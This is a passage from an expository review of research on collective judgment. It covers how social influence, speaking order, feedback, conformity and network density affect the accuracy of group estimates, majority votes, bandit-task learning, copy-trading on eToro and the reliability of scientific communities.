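In all these experiments, the researchers decided whose answers each participant saw. In 2020, Almaatouq and different colleagues published two experiments, with 719 and 702 people, in which some participants could choose for themselves. In each of 20 rounds, participants in groups of 12 estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the dots follow a line. In most conditions, they could see up to three other people's answers before settling on their own.

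Some people got clearer plots than others, and the clarity changed halfway through, so a good person to follow at first might not remain one. In the first experiment, everyone learned the right answer after each round. The researchers compared people who worked alone, people with three fixed contacts, and people who could choose new contacts every round. In the second, those who could choose contacts learned nothing about accuracy, only their own accuracy, or their contacts' accuracy as well. The researchers concluded that networks improve a group's estimates when people can choose whom to follow and see how well others have done.

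This does not contradict Golub and Jackson, who assume fixed weights and no feedback. Unequal influence is harmful in their model because it is unrelated to accuracy or grows too large. When people can see who has been accurate, they give more weight to members whose estimates deserve it.

In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) reexamined the individual decisions in these data. When participants could choose their contacts and see how accurate they were, they gave less weight to their own estimates than in the other conditions. Participants still gave their own estimate roughly 3 to 15 times the weight of any one other person's, depending on the condition and the model.

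Denton and colleagues also found that people often don't average. If two people say that none of the jelly beans in a jar are red and two say that all of them are, hardly anyone will conclude that half are. In their preferred model, people tend to adopt an estimate that has others close to it. By their main measure of fit, this model predicted participants' revised answers better than DeGroot's rule did in all five conditions with visible contacts, though another measure gave mixed results. Their comparison used only the contacts' first answers, although participants could also watch those answers change.

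In Denton and colleagues' simulations, following clusters left groups further from the truth than averaging did, even when members kept replacing inaccurate contacts with better ones. Denton and colleagues aren't sure why.

Where feedback is impossible, someone else can choose the members' contacts. Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, used algorithms that changed who saw whom while people were estimating. The algorithms could improve a group's estimates without being given the right answer, but the benefit again depended on how the first estimates were distributed.

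### Why choices behave differently from numbers

People can average their estimates, but a committee choosing between two candidates has to pick one. Suppose the five people from the jar example now have to choose between X and Y. The hub starts with Y and the other four with X. Each person repeatedly picks someone at random, with the same weights as before, and copies that person's current choice. Picking oneself means no change. The group eventually agrees on one option, and the chance that it is X equals the combined influence of those who started with X, which is one half. Y therefore wins half the time, although only one person in five preferred it. If everyone had equal influence, Y would win 20% of the time.

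Equal influence makes a large crowd accurate when people average, but not when they copy one another in this way. Suppose a million people each pick the better option with probability 0.6 when judging alone, and then copy one another until they all agree, without evaluating the options again. About 60% of them start with the better option, so the crowd settles on it only about 60% of the time. If they instead treated a choice of X as 1 and a choice of Y as 0, and averaged those numbers, everyone would end up at about 0.6 if X was better or 0.4 if Y was, and would know which option had more support.

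Averaging differs from copying a choice because it keeps a trace of every first judgment instead of replacing one judgment with another. A group that has to choose can therefore get some of the benefits of averaging if its members exchange numerical estimates before choosing, such as how likely they think it is that X is better. Golub and Jackson's model covers beliefs of this kind. If people exchange only their choices and over-respond to the majority, the critical threshold applies. DeGroot's rule has no such threshold because its weights don't depend on what anyone thinks. Becker and colleagues found in 2022 that exchanging answers to two-option questions tends to enlarge whichever majority a group starts with.

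A hub can also be more useful when the task is to find a solution than when it is to estimate a number. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* studied groups that had to search for a correct answer and adapt when a better one emerged later. People at the edge of a centralized network had little contact with one another, so they were less likely to get stuck on an early consensus. The hub learned from them and quickly spread the correct answer. This advantage disappeared when information flowed only from the hub to the edge, as is typical online, where people follow a hub that does not follow them back.

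## Speaking in turn or all at once: why experiments disagree

When a factual question has two possible answers, some experiments find that seeing other people's choices makes majorities less reliable. Others find that it helps groups that begin mostly right and hurts groups that begin mostly wrong.

### Three experiments

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) had people take turns answering questions such as which of two lines was longer or which of two paintings was a Van Gogh. In each of eight laboratory sessions, they compared people who could see how often earlier members of their group had chosen each answer with people who could not. On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, majorities were right 160 times out of 200 with influence and 179 times without it. Frey and van de Rijt report that influence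 produced fewer correct majorities in seven sessions and the same number in the eighth, so one unusual group can't explain the gap. Individual accuracy still rose with influence, as in the earlier example of the ten committees.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, let people revise together. Each of 60 groups of 20 considered one question, such as whether a jar held more or fewer than 350 sweets. Everyone answered alone, saw a list and a tally of the others' answers, and had two chances to revise. In the 33 groups that began with a correct majority, the share of members with the right answer rose by 9.3 percentage points on average. In the 26 that began with a wrong majority, it fell by 6.3 points. (One group began evenly split.)

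These results conflict less than they seem, because Becker and colleagues measured individual accuracy, while Frey and van de Rijt found harm to collective accuracy. None of the 33 groups that began mostly right lost any accuracy, so every correct majority remained. Only four of the 26 groups that began mostly wrong improved, and three of those were estimating Coca-Cola's market value, which Becker and colleagues suspect some people had time to look up. Two rounds of revision therefore made most majorities larger but changed the majority answer in few groups, if any.

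Members who started out wrong did change their answers more often than those who started out right, 21% against 13%. A similar difference, described in the last section, moved a group's average estimate towards the truth. Here it was too small to overcome the influence of a wrong majority.

*Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011) reports an experiment that combined private answers with turn-taking. At Hokkaido University, two groups of 52 students took a 120-question quiz, with questions such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee flaps its wings more often. Each student answered alone, then answered again after seeing how many earlier students had chosen each answer. The table shows how the 240 sequences of answers ended.

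| Share of right answers | Answering alone | Seeing all earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 24 | 62 |
| 35–65% | 125 | 27 |
| Above 65% | 91 | 151 |

With influence, few sequences ended near an even split, and 76 of the 240 ended with a wrong majority. In some of those 76, most students would have been wrong without influence too. Of the 137 sequences in which more than 55% of students were right when answering alone, 11 ended with a wrong majority under influence. Of the 60 in which fewer than 45% were right when answering alone, 11 did not end with a wrong majority under influence.

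Mori and colleagues also estimated how many students were copiers. They assumed that a student either knows the answer or guesses, so if 60% are right alone, 80% don't know. In their fitted model, wrong majorities can last forever only on questions where more than 93.4% of people don't know the answer. On the hardest questions in the experiment, doubling the length of the lines would reduce the variance between them by only about 6%. They acknowledge that their threshold relies heavily on simulation, because lines of about 50 people are too short to show whether a wrong majority would last.

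### How members can improve while majorities get worse

Yang and Grenier explain the conflicting results by combining three factors: how much weight people give to others' choices, how hard the question is, and whether people answer in turn or revise together. They use three groups of three to illustrate the effect of answering in turn.

Suppose there are three groups of three people. When everyone judges alone, two members of each group are right and one is wrong, so six of the nine answers and all three majorities are right. When the members speak in turn instead, someone with the right answer speaks first in two of the groups, and the mistaken member copies that answer, making the group unanimous. In the third group, the mistaken member speaks first and one of the others copies the wrong answer, leaving only one member right. Seven of the nine answers are now right, but only two of the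 three majorities are. The extra right answers went to groups that would have had a correct majority without them, which Yang and Grenier compare to gerrymandering.

The same process has the opposite effect on a counterintuitive question that only one member of each group would answer correctly alone. The number of right answers falls from three of nine to two, but the number of groups with a correct majority rises from zero to one. In that group, the member who is right speaks first and persuades another.

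In Yang and Grenier's model, a person's chance of giving the right answer is

$$P = (1-w)\,I + w\,S(x)$$

Here *I* is independent accuracy, *x* is the share of others seen to give the right answer, and *S* is the earlier conformity function with *α* = 2. The weight on others' choices is *w*. When people speak in turn, it depends on the number *n* who have already answered:

$$w = \frac{a\,n}{1+a\,n}$$

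With *a* = 1/3, the first person judges alone, and the weight reaches one half once three people have answered. If *I* = 0.6, the second person is right 70% of the time after a right answer and 45% of the time after a wrong one. By the same calculation, five people who speak in turn reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, compared with 68% when they judge alone.

The formula counts how many people chose each answer and ignores the order in which they chose. *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025) offers some support for this simplification. Participants who saw eleven earlier choices of an escape route mainly followed the majority and did not give recent choices more weight. By contrast, the zebrafish described earlier mostly followed the last fish.

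When people revise together, everyone first answers alone and then applies the formula in each round with a fixed *w*. If *I* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.5, and by bad luck only nine of 21 people start out right, the expected share of right answers rises from 43% to 48% after one revision, 53% after two and 58% after three. The group can therefore correct an early mistake, whereas people who speak in turn can't take back what they have said. If *w* is very large, though, members hardly use their own judgment, and the group can settle on either answer by chance.

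Yang and Grenier simulated 400 groups of 21 for each combination of difficulty and influence. The table shows how influence changed collective accuracy.

| Question | Speaking in turn | Revising together, moderate influence | Revising together, very strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right alone | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Most people wrong alone | Higher | Lower | Higher |

The second row reverses the first because the model treats the two answers alike. Revising together helps on easy questions only if people over-respond to majorities. With *α* = 0.5, influence lowers collective accuracy on these questions in both formats.

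### Testing the explanation

In the model, if influence is strong enough, groups facing the same question can end up in two clusters, one mostly right and one mostly wrong. Yang and Grenier looked for these clusters in Frey and van de Rijt's laboratory and online experiments, and in experiments by Mori and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. They kept only questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly on their own.

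In the three sequential experiments, two bell curves fitted the results better than one when there was social influence, but one fitted better when there was none. In the synchronous experiment, one curve fitted better in both cases. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the synchronous experiment having only two rounds of revision. Their simulated groups also form one cluster after two rounds, but two after 100.

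That explanation is plausible, but only 20 of the 60 synchronous groups faced questions in the chosen range, so a second cluster would have been easy to miss. The clusters in the sequential experiments could also have come from pooling different questions. If every group went wrong on a question that 42% of people get right alone, and every group went right on one that 58% get right alone, the pooled results would form two clusters even though each question led to only one outcome.

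Data from Mori and colleagues suggest that a question's initial lean, the answer most students choose alone, accounts for much of the pattern. When 35–45% of students were right alone, 28 of 36 sequences ended with a wrong majority under social influence. When 55–65% were right alone, only nine of 46 did. The sequences that went against the initial lean are better evidence that early chance events matter.

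Yang and Grenier's conference paper reports no new experiment, and they chose the model's settings when the results were already available. They used *a* = 0.33 for the face-to-face and laboratory experiments, *a* = 0.08 for the online one and *w* = 0.75 for the synchronous one. The good match between simulated and real groups is therefore weak evidence for the model.

Frey and van de Rijt's own regressions imply a flatter response than these settings do. At its steepest, the response in their laboratory has a slope of about 0.9, whereas the model's slope is already about 1.6 for the twelfth person. In the online groups of 100, the slope was about 0.6 among the first fifty people and 0.9 among the rest. (It was also lower when people earned money only for their own answers, the opposite of the pattern in the London map experiment.)

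By the earlier rule, a lead fades if the slope is below one. The more exact slope for the last fifty people is 0.94. At that slope, a lead on an evenly balanced question would shrink by only about 4% as the line grew from 50 people to 100. Frey and van de Rijt found that early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared online, while wrong majorities on difficult questions did not tend to correct themselves. We can't tell from lines of 100 people whether a lead is truly locked in or shrinking that slowly.

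The predictions for counterintuitive questions have mixed support. Yang and Grenier simulated such questions, while Frey and van de Rijt had data on them. On the five laboratory questions that most people got wrong when answering alone, correct majorities rose from 14 of 40 without influence to 23 of 40 with it, as predicted, though the difference could be due to chance. Individual accuracy was predicted to fall but rose from 41% to 57%. In the online groups of 100, correct majorities rose from 9% to 30%, while individual accuracy barely changed. Groups of 15 showed no clear change in either measure.

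The predicted benefit of revising together also depends on a doubtful assumption. In the simulations, people form a new judgment at every revision, independent of their last one, so on an evenly balanced question half of them would change their answer each time. Far fewer of Becker and colleagues' participants did so, as the 13% and 21% above show.

If people instead keep their original judgment and give it half the weight, the group with nine right members out of 21 would fall, on average, from 43% right to 39% after one revision, so its wrong majority would grow. Revising together would then mostly preserve the majority produced by independent voting, which is roughly what Becker and colleagues observed. The evidence that speaking in turn harms majorities on easy questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that revising together improves them.

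A new experiment would have to randomly assign people to groups that answer the same questions alone, in turn, or together over many rounds, and fix the model's settings in advance. Compared with answering alone, revising together should make majorities right more often on easy questions, and speaking in turn should make them right less often. Both effects should reverse on counterintuitive questions. Reliably detecting a gap such as 80% versus 90% correct majorities takes about 200 groups in each condition, and many of them would have to answer the same question to show whether it really has two outcomes.

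### Recording a judgment first

Even if part of the model is wrong, people should still write down their answers before hearing anyone else's, and the group should reveal them all at once. Yang and Grenier suggest using live polls for this, or the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, see a summary of the answers and then revise. If the group has to vote, Becker and colleagues recommend counting independent votes, which also keeps the size of the majority informative. In one of their groups, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74% after people saw one another's choices, although nobody had supplied new evidence.

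A similar inflation appears outside the laboratory. In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 198,275 votes cast between 2003 and 2013 in elections of Wikipedia administrators. Editors vote publicly over about a week and usually give a reason. Later voters more often gave thin reasons that deferred to others, such as "per nom", which means they agreed with the nominator. This pattern disappeared when Chen and colleagues accounted for how much earlier voters had written, so later voters may have had little left to add.

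Administrators elected with more of these thin endorsements were no less active afterwards and no more likely to lose the role for misconduct. So even if fewer people examined a candidate than a large majority suggests, the choice need not be bad. But the comparison covers only winners, so it cannot show whether early opposition made good candidates lose.

Letting people choose when to speak may also work better than a fixed order. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, model people who gather evidence until they feel confident enough to decide. The first decision can set off waves of followers, but the person who makes it has reached the required level of confidence. In this model, larger groups have more accurate majorities, though people still undecided after the waves tend to make worse decisions, and this problem grows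 with group size.

Having members write down their own answers first does little if the group then ignores those answers. Every student in Mori and colleagues' experiment answered alone first, but later students saw only answers that social influence had already affected, and wrong majorities still spread. For the first answers to help, the other members have to see them or the group has to count them as the votes.

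Independent answers also don't help when most people would be wrong on their own. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes difficult questions from tricky ones, which people are likely to answer confidently but wrongly. In its Delphi-style experiments, the group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning came from people willing to say they were undecided, so it may help to offer "undecided" as a first answer. Speaking in turn does little to solve this, since even the improved majorities in the online groups of 100 were wrong 70% of the time. A group also rarely knows that its first instinct will be wrong.

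Exchanging numerical estimates before a vote, as the last section suggested, does not always help either. Becker and colleagues describe a group that estimated the calories in a meal containing 729. At first, 74% of its members gave estimates below 600. After they saw one another's estimates, the group's average moved closer to the truth, from 435 to 466. But the share below 600 rose to 84%, because members had moved towards an average that was itself below 600.

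Becker and colleagues therefore advise groups to average their final estimates and compare the average with the cut-off instead of voting. Here the average would still have given the wrong answer, but its move towards 600 would have been a reason for doubt, while the vote suggested growing certainty.

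## Copying when the results of choices come back

The groups in the last section answered each question once, so the right answer could not influence what they chose next. People make many other choices repeatedly and get a good or bad result each time. Researchers study these choices with bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In a two-armed bandit, a person chooses repeatedly between two options whose payoffs vary by chance. The better option has the higher average payoff, but the person does not know the averages and can learn about them only from the payoffs.

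### A group that remembers for its members

Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017), in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, analyze a rule that requires almost no memory. In each round, every option has either a good or a bad result, which is the same for everyone. Each member then does two things:

1. The member considers whatever a randomly picked person chose in the last round. With a small probability *μ*, the member considers a random option instead.
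2. The member checks that option's latest result and adopts the option with probability *β* if the result was good, or 1 − *β* if it was bad. A member who does not adopt it sits out the round.

If 1,000 members start evenly split between X and Y, with *β* = 0.6 and no random picks, 500 consider each option. When X has a good result and Y a bad one, 300 of the 500 considering X adopt it, compared with 200 of the 500 considering Y. X now has 60% of the choices. If the same thing happens again, X rises to 69%. If Y then does well and X badly, X falls back to 60%.

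Each round multiplies the odds of X by 1.5 if only X did well, divides them by 1.5 if only Y did well, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After any number of rounds, the odds are

$$1.5^{\,(\text{good results for X})\,-\,(\text{good results for Y})}$$

Nobody looks at more than one result at a time, but X's popularity reflects all of them. Suppose X does well in 60% of rounds and Y in 40%. After 100 rounds, X has had 20 more good results on average, which makes the odds about 3,300 to 1. In a very large group, Y would be ahead at that point less than 1% of the time.

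Proportional copying had no such effect in the earlier models, because their evaluators split 60–40 no matter how popular X became. Here members check every option before adopting it, so a small advantage compounds each round.

Copying and checking results are both necessary. If members copied without checking results, they would wander between the options, like Kirman's ants. If they checked results without copying, they would start every round from an even split, and X's share would average only 52%.

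Computer scientists use the same arithmetic in the multiplicative weights method. A single decision-maker gives each option a weight, multiplies it by a larger factor after a good result than after a bad one, and chooses options in proportion to their weights. For *k* options, the version that matches the group is

$$W_j^{\text{new}} = \left[(1-\mu)\,W_j + \frac{\mu}{k}\sum_{i} W_i\right] \times \begin{cases}\beta & \text{after a good result}\\ 1-\beta & \text{after a bad result}\end{cases}$$

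The bracket corresponds to the first step of the rule, and the factor after it corresponds to the second. In an infinitely large group, each option's share of the choices equals its share of the total weight, so the group carries out the method without any member tracking the weights.

### What the theorem requires

Celis and colleagues measure success by regret. If a good result counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, regret is the average payoff of always choosing the best option minus the average payoff that the group gets. They prove that regret is at most 6*δ*, where *δ* = ln(*β*/(1 − *β*)), under four conditions:

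- *β* is above one half but no more than about 0.73, so members respond to results, but not too strongly.
- *μ* is above zero but no more than *δ*²/6. Without random picks, an option that lost its last supporter could never return.
- The group has had at least ln *k*/*δ*² rounds.
- The group is very large, with roughly *k* to the power 1/*δ*² members or more.

This guarantee is almost useless for real groups. With *β* = 0.6, it limits regret to about 2.4, but regret can never exceed 1. In the example with X and Y, choosing by coin toss gives a regret of 0.1. Guaranteeing a regret that low requires *δ* = 1/60, which means adopting an option 50.4% of the time after a good result and 49.6% after a bad one. The theorem then requires about 2,500 rounds and about 2³⁶⁰⁰ members, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

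The number is so large because the proof allows the gap between a finite group and an infinite one to grow fivefold every round. The earlier calculation for X and Y shows that a very large group can do much better than the guarantee. Celis and colleagues put a limit on the average regret rather than promising that a group will settle on the best option for good, because that option's popularity can drop sharply even after many rounds.

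The rule also relies on proportional copying. If members over-respond to popularity, with *α* = 2 in the earlier conformity function, each round squares the odds before the results count. When 60% of the choices are for Y, squaring turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 2.25 to 1, and the worst possible results only bring them back to 1.5 to 1. Once Y is above 60%, no run of results can end its lead. With *α* = 0.5, the group gradually forgets old results, and neither option can rise above 69%, however good it is.

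In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) also found, in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 members and 5 to 100 options, that groups did far better when members copied in proportion to each option's popularity than when they responded even slightly more or less strongly to it. Members' errors about how often the best option does well mattered much less.

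### Newcomers and word of mouth

A better option that arrives late still needs many rounds to take the lead. If X starts with 1% of the choices in the example above, it needs about 12 more good results than Y to overtake it, which happens after about 60 rounds on average.

*Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1993) had already described this weakness in groups choosing between two technologies. Group members ignore historical data but may lean towards the more popular technology. In some cases the group chooses fairly efficiently in the long run, even if each technology is better for some members, but it can adjust slowly when a superior technology first appears. Celis and colleagues show that their model includes one of Ellison and Fudenberg's as a special case.

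In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995), Ellison and Fudenberg considered people who learn by asking others. Everyone may end up with the option that is better on average, which tends to happen when each person asks only a few others. A likely reason is that people cannot switch to an option they have not heard about. If 90% of people use the better option, X, and the rest use Y, someone who asks two others hears only about X 81% of the time, compared with 12% for someone who asks twenty. When people ask many others, almost all of them hear about Y, and one lucky round for Y can draw many of them away from X. The next section describes Kevin Zollman's later finding that limited communication has a similar advantage in models of scientists.

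### Traders who follow traders

The trading website eToro is a field test with real money. Its users can follow another user, and the site automatically copies that person's trades. Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, analyzed a year of activity by 57,455 users. They treated the choice of whom to follow as a bandit task with about 10,000 options on an average day. A trader's popularity is their number of followers, and a profitable day counts as a good result. The model is almost the same as Celis and colleagues' rule, except that someone who rejects one trader considers another instead of sitting out.

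If people follow this rule, a good day should attract many new followers to a popular trader but few to an unpopular one, because hardly anyone considers the unpopular trader. The data fit this pattern. A regression with separate effects for popularity and performance explained 27% of the variation in new followers, and adding the product of the two raised this to 37%. Performance over the previous 30 days explained less than 1% by itself. In a 2016 analysis of the same website, Krafft and colleagues had also found that the model fitted best when people responded in direct proportion to popularity.

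Users responded only weakly to results, though. The best-fitting value of *β* was 0.51, so a good day raised a trader's odds of being copied by about 4% relative to a rival who had a bad day. At that rate, a trader with a tenth of a rival's followers would need 58 more good days than the rival to catch up. When Krafft and colleagues simulated the rule on the actual trading records, groups that responded more strongly to results earned more.

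They also tested whether popularity summarized the traders' past results, as it does in the model. They used each trader's full record to calculate the probability that the trader was among the best, then compared it with the trader's popularity. The correlation was 0.03 across all traders and 0.17 among those with at least one follower (0.06 and 0.43 on a logarithmic scale). These correlations show a loose connection at best, though Krafft and colleagues conclude that popularity reflects a rational assessment of the evidence.

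The website may also have contributed to the pattern, because it let users sort traders by popularity. Most traders had average returns close to zero before fees, so there may have been few good ones to find. The study supports the model's account of how people choose whom to follow better than it supports the claim that the group learns well.

### When the best option changes

Most people remember more than one result. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, a 2023 review, describes a common type of model in which people keep a running estimate of each option's payoff and update it whenever they choose that option. As in Yang and Grenier's model, each choice is a weighted mix of the person's own judgment and copying, but here that judgment changes with experience. People gain experience only with the options they choose.

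Researchers fitted a model of this kind to the choices of 699 people in an online experiment published in 2019. There were 126 people who played alone and 573 who played in groups of up to 27. Everyone chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds, and group members could see how many others had chosen each machine in the previous round. For the first 40 rounds, one machine paid more than the other two. Then, without warning, one of the other two became the best. The researchers made the task harder by reducing the difference between the machines' average payoffs from 1.26 cents to 0.74 or 0.3 cents.

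People in larger groups gave more weight to copying. The average conformity exponent, *α* in the earlier formula, was higher in the medium task (3.0) and the hard task (2.7) than in the easy one (1.65), but a smaller share of people followed the majority at all in the harder tasks.

In the medium task, groups did better than people playing alone for most of the first 40 rounds. They fell behind for a few rounds after the change but were ahead again by the end. Larger groups were more likely than smaller ones to stay with the outdated machine. In the easy task, larger groups adapted better, and in the hard task size made little visible difference. In simulations with the fitted settings, small groups did better than large ones after the change in 69.5% of runs of the medium task, while large groups did better in 59.5% of runs of the easy one.

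The model's average settings are consistent with this. A copying weight of about 0.3 and an exponent of 3 give a slope of 0.9 near an even split, just below the level at which a majority sustains itself. Such groups should be slow to change but not permanently stuck. The evidence on group size is limited, though, because the opposite results depend on a few large groups, which included only 43 people in the easy task and 52 in the medium one.

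### Copying after bad luck

People can also abandon the better option because of their own experience. Someone who has a bad meal at a new restaurant may never go back, even if the food there is usually excellent, whereas someone who has an unusually good meal will go back and find out what the restaurant is normally like. Mistakes caused by bad luck therefore last longer than those caused by good luck, a pattern psychologists call the hot stove effect.

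Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, examine whether copying makes people more likely to avoid a risky option that pays more on average. In their main task, a safe option always pays 1, and a risky option pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, so it pays less than the safe one about 31% of the time. People who react strongly to recent payoffs and rarely explore end up avoiding the risky option.

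Copying can help such people even when most of the group prefers the safe option. Suppose that 70% of the group choose it, and that after some bad luck a member would choose the risky option only 10% of the time. Copying someone at random would raise this to 30%, and copying with an exponent of 2 would raise it to 16%. People therefore try the risky option more often, and some of them get good payoffs and change their minds. As fewer people choose the safe option, fewer copy it, and once most people choose the risky option, copying reinforces that choice. With an exponent of 4, however, a copier would choose the risky option only 3% of the time, so copying would make people try it even less.

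Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also describe this process with a simpler set of equations. Suppose 70% of those who try the risky option come to prefer it, and people move to the option they prefer with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.2. With an exponent of 2, the equations give these long-run results.

| Weight on copying | Share choosing the risky option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 52% |
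| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.7 | 87% or 16%, depending on the start |

Without copying, most people choose the safe option even though most of those who try the risky one like it. Moderate copying corrects this from any starting point. Heavier copying can correct it more fully, but it also makes lock-in possible.

In the experiment, 185 people played alone and 400 played in groups of two to eight. Group members who gave more weight to copying chose the risky option more often, as predicted. But the researchers estimated those weights from the same choices, so the link does not show that copying caused the risk-taking. After they allowed for differences in how people learned and copied, being in a group had no clear effect in the three tasks where the risky option was better.

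Toyokawa and Gaissmaier acknowledge that a full switch to the better option was not widespread. The average weight on copying was only about 0.1, and most people reacted too mildly to recent payoffs to suffer much from the hot stove effect. In a fourth task, where the risky option was worse, copying made decisions slightly worse. The model shows how copying could help a group overcome its members' bad luck, but the experiment provides only weak evidence that it does.

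### Learning from the group's choice

A fish that wants to turn left may have to follow its shoal to the right, and it then learns what was on the right. In *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, Kao, Miller and colleagues (2014) simulated how this affects learning. As in Kao and Couzin's model, each animal has one cue of its own and one that the whole group shares. The animals vote, and they all go where the majority chooses. Each animal then updates its trust in the cues that pointed to the chosen option, depending on whether the choice was right.

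Suppose the separate cue is right 60% of the time and the shared cue 70% of the time. An animal learning alone comes to rely on the shared cue. If 21 such animals later form a group and follow that cue, the group is right 70% of the time. If they all used their separate cues instead, the majority would be right about 83% of the time.

In the simulations, animals that learn in a group come to rely more on the separate cue, and this shift is larger in larger groups. If an animal's separate cue is wrong but the majority chooses correctly, the animal doesn't lose trust in that cue, because the cue didn't point to the option the group chose. If the shared cue leads the whole group to the wrong place, every animal trusts it less. The animals don't need to know how large their group is or which cue the others share for this to happen.

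After 1,000 decisions, the simulated groups were close to the best accuracy possible with majority voting. Groups whose members had learned alone were less accurate, and the gap widened as groups grew. The simulated animals could also adjust when groups split or merged, or when a cue became less reliable. Kao and colleagues assume that group members share rewards equally and learn by the same rule as isolated animals. Experimenters have yet to test these assumptions in groups that move together.

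## How densely a group should be connected

In most of the groups described so far, everyone could see what everyone else chose. Members of real groups usually see the choices of only some of the others. The density of a group is the share of possible links between its members that exist. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. Ten people standing in a circle, each in touch only with the two beside them, have 10 of 45 possible links, a density of 22%.

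More links between members spread a good option faster, but they can also end the search for a better one too early. In the simulations in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, giving members more neighbours raised the group's average skill level until it levelled off, but reduced the number of different things the group discovered.

### Scientists who share their results

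*Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) studies people who choose repeatedly between actions with unknown payoffs and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, they all get the same payoff in the long run. So if the actions have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one.

Whether a group settles on the better action depends on who sees whose results. In one case Bala and Goyal study, infinitely many people stand in a line and see only the results of the person on either side. Under mild assumptions about their initial beliefs, they are certain to find the better action. Adding a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone sees, can lead the whole society to settle on the worse action. This can happen because the family's unlucky results mislead everyone at once instead of only the people nearby.

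An extra link can hurt a group even when its members weigh one another's evidence rather than copy one another. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) explains how, using the example of four medical researchers, A to D, who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% respectively, so C and D try it while A and B stay with the old one.

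Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Each result like this has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once all four researchers have heard both results, the probabilities they give to the new treatment being better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so nobody tries it again. Work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. When the new treatment is better, this happens 16% of the time. If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial.

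Zollman simulated groups of up to ten researchers in a circle, in a circle with one member linked to everyone, and in a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. The circle was right most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network settled much faster. When ten researchers chose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, the circle found the better treatment in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%.

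He also compared every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and denser networks did worse. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference. A hub therefore harms these groups only by adding links, whereas in groups that average their estimates it does harm by having too much influence. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

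Sparse networks did better because they kept the new treatment in use for longer. After disappointing results, four times as many people changed treatment in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

All this applies only when the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, researchers in every network eventually learn this, and density affects only how long it takes. In 2010, Zollman added that a group needs diversity of opinion that lasts for a while. Either sparse links or researchers who start with strong convictions can provide it.

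### Only for hard problems and small groups

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with other settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). In Zollman's version, each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round, and the new treatment's success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. At 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials makes the new treatment look worse than the old one about 46% of the time. That falls to about 25% at a success rate of 51%, and to about 5% at 52.5%.

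The advantage of sparse networks shrinks accordingly. With ten researchers, the circle beat the complete network by less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and had no advantage at 52.5% or above. Larger groups also gain less from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the circle was right in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

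The circle's advantage is therefore largest when the treatments are almost equally good and choosing the worse one does little harm. If one treatment cures one more patient in a thousand than the other, raising the chance of finding it from 89% to 97% cures, on average, one more patient in 12,500. The choice of network can matter more when evidence arrives in small batches. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, at a success rate of 51%, running fewer trials per round increased the circle's advantage.

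Even then, the problem is too little evidence, so withholding evidence from members is an odd way to solve it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest letting everyone see all the data and preventing hasty conclusions in other ways, such as requiring a minimum amount of evidence or having some researchers keep testing the less promising option. In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, groups of eight did better in a circle when members tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but better in a complete network when they tried it 35% of the time. The difference between the networks shrank as the gap between the options grew.

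Nobody knows how many real research communities face problems hard enough for the effect to appear. Zollman (2025) himself now concludes that network structure and belief have no simple relationship. A network can also affect people outside it. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) extends the model to a public that watches the scientists. In this extended model, when nobody is biased, a densely connected scientific community makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory.

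### Searching among many solutions

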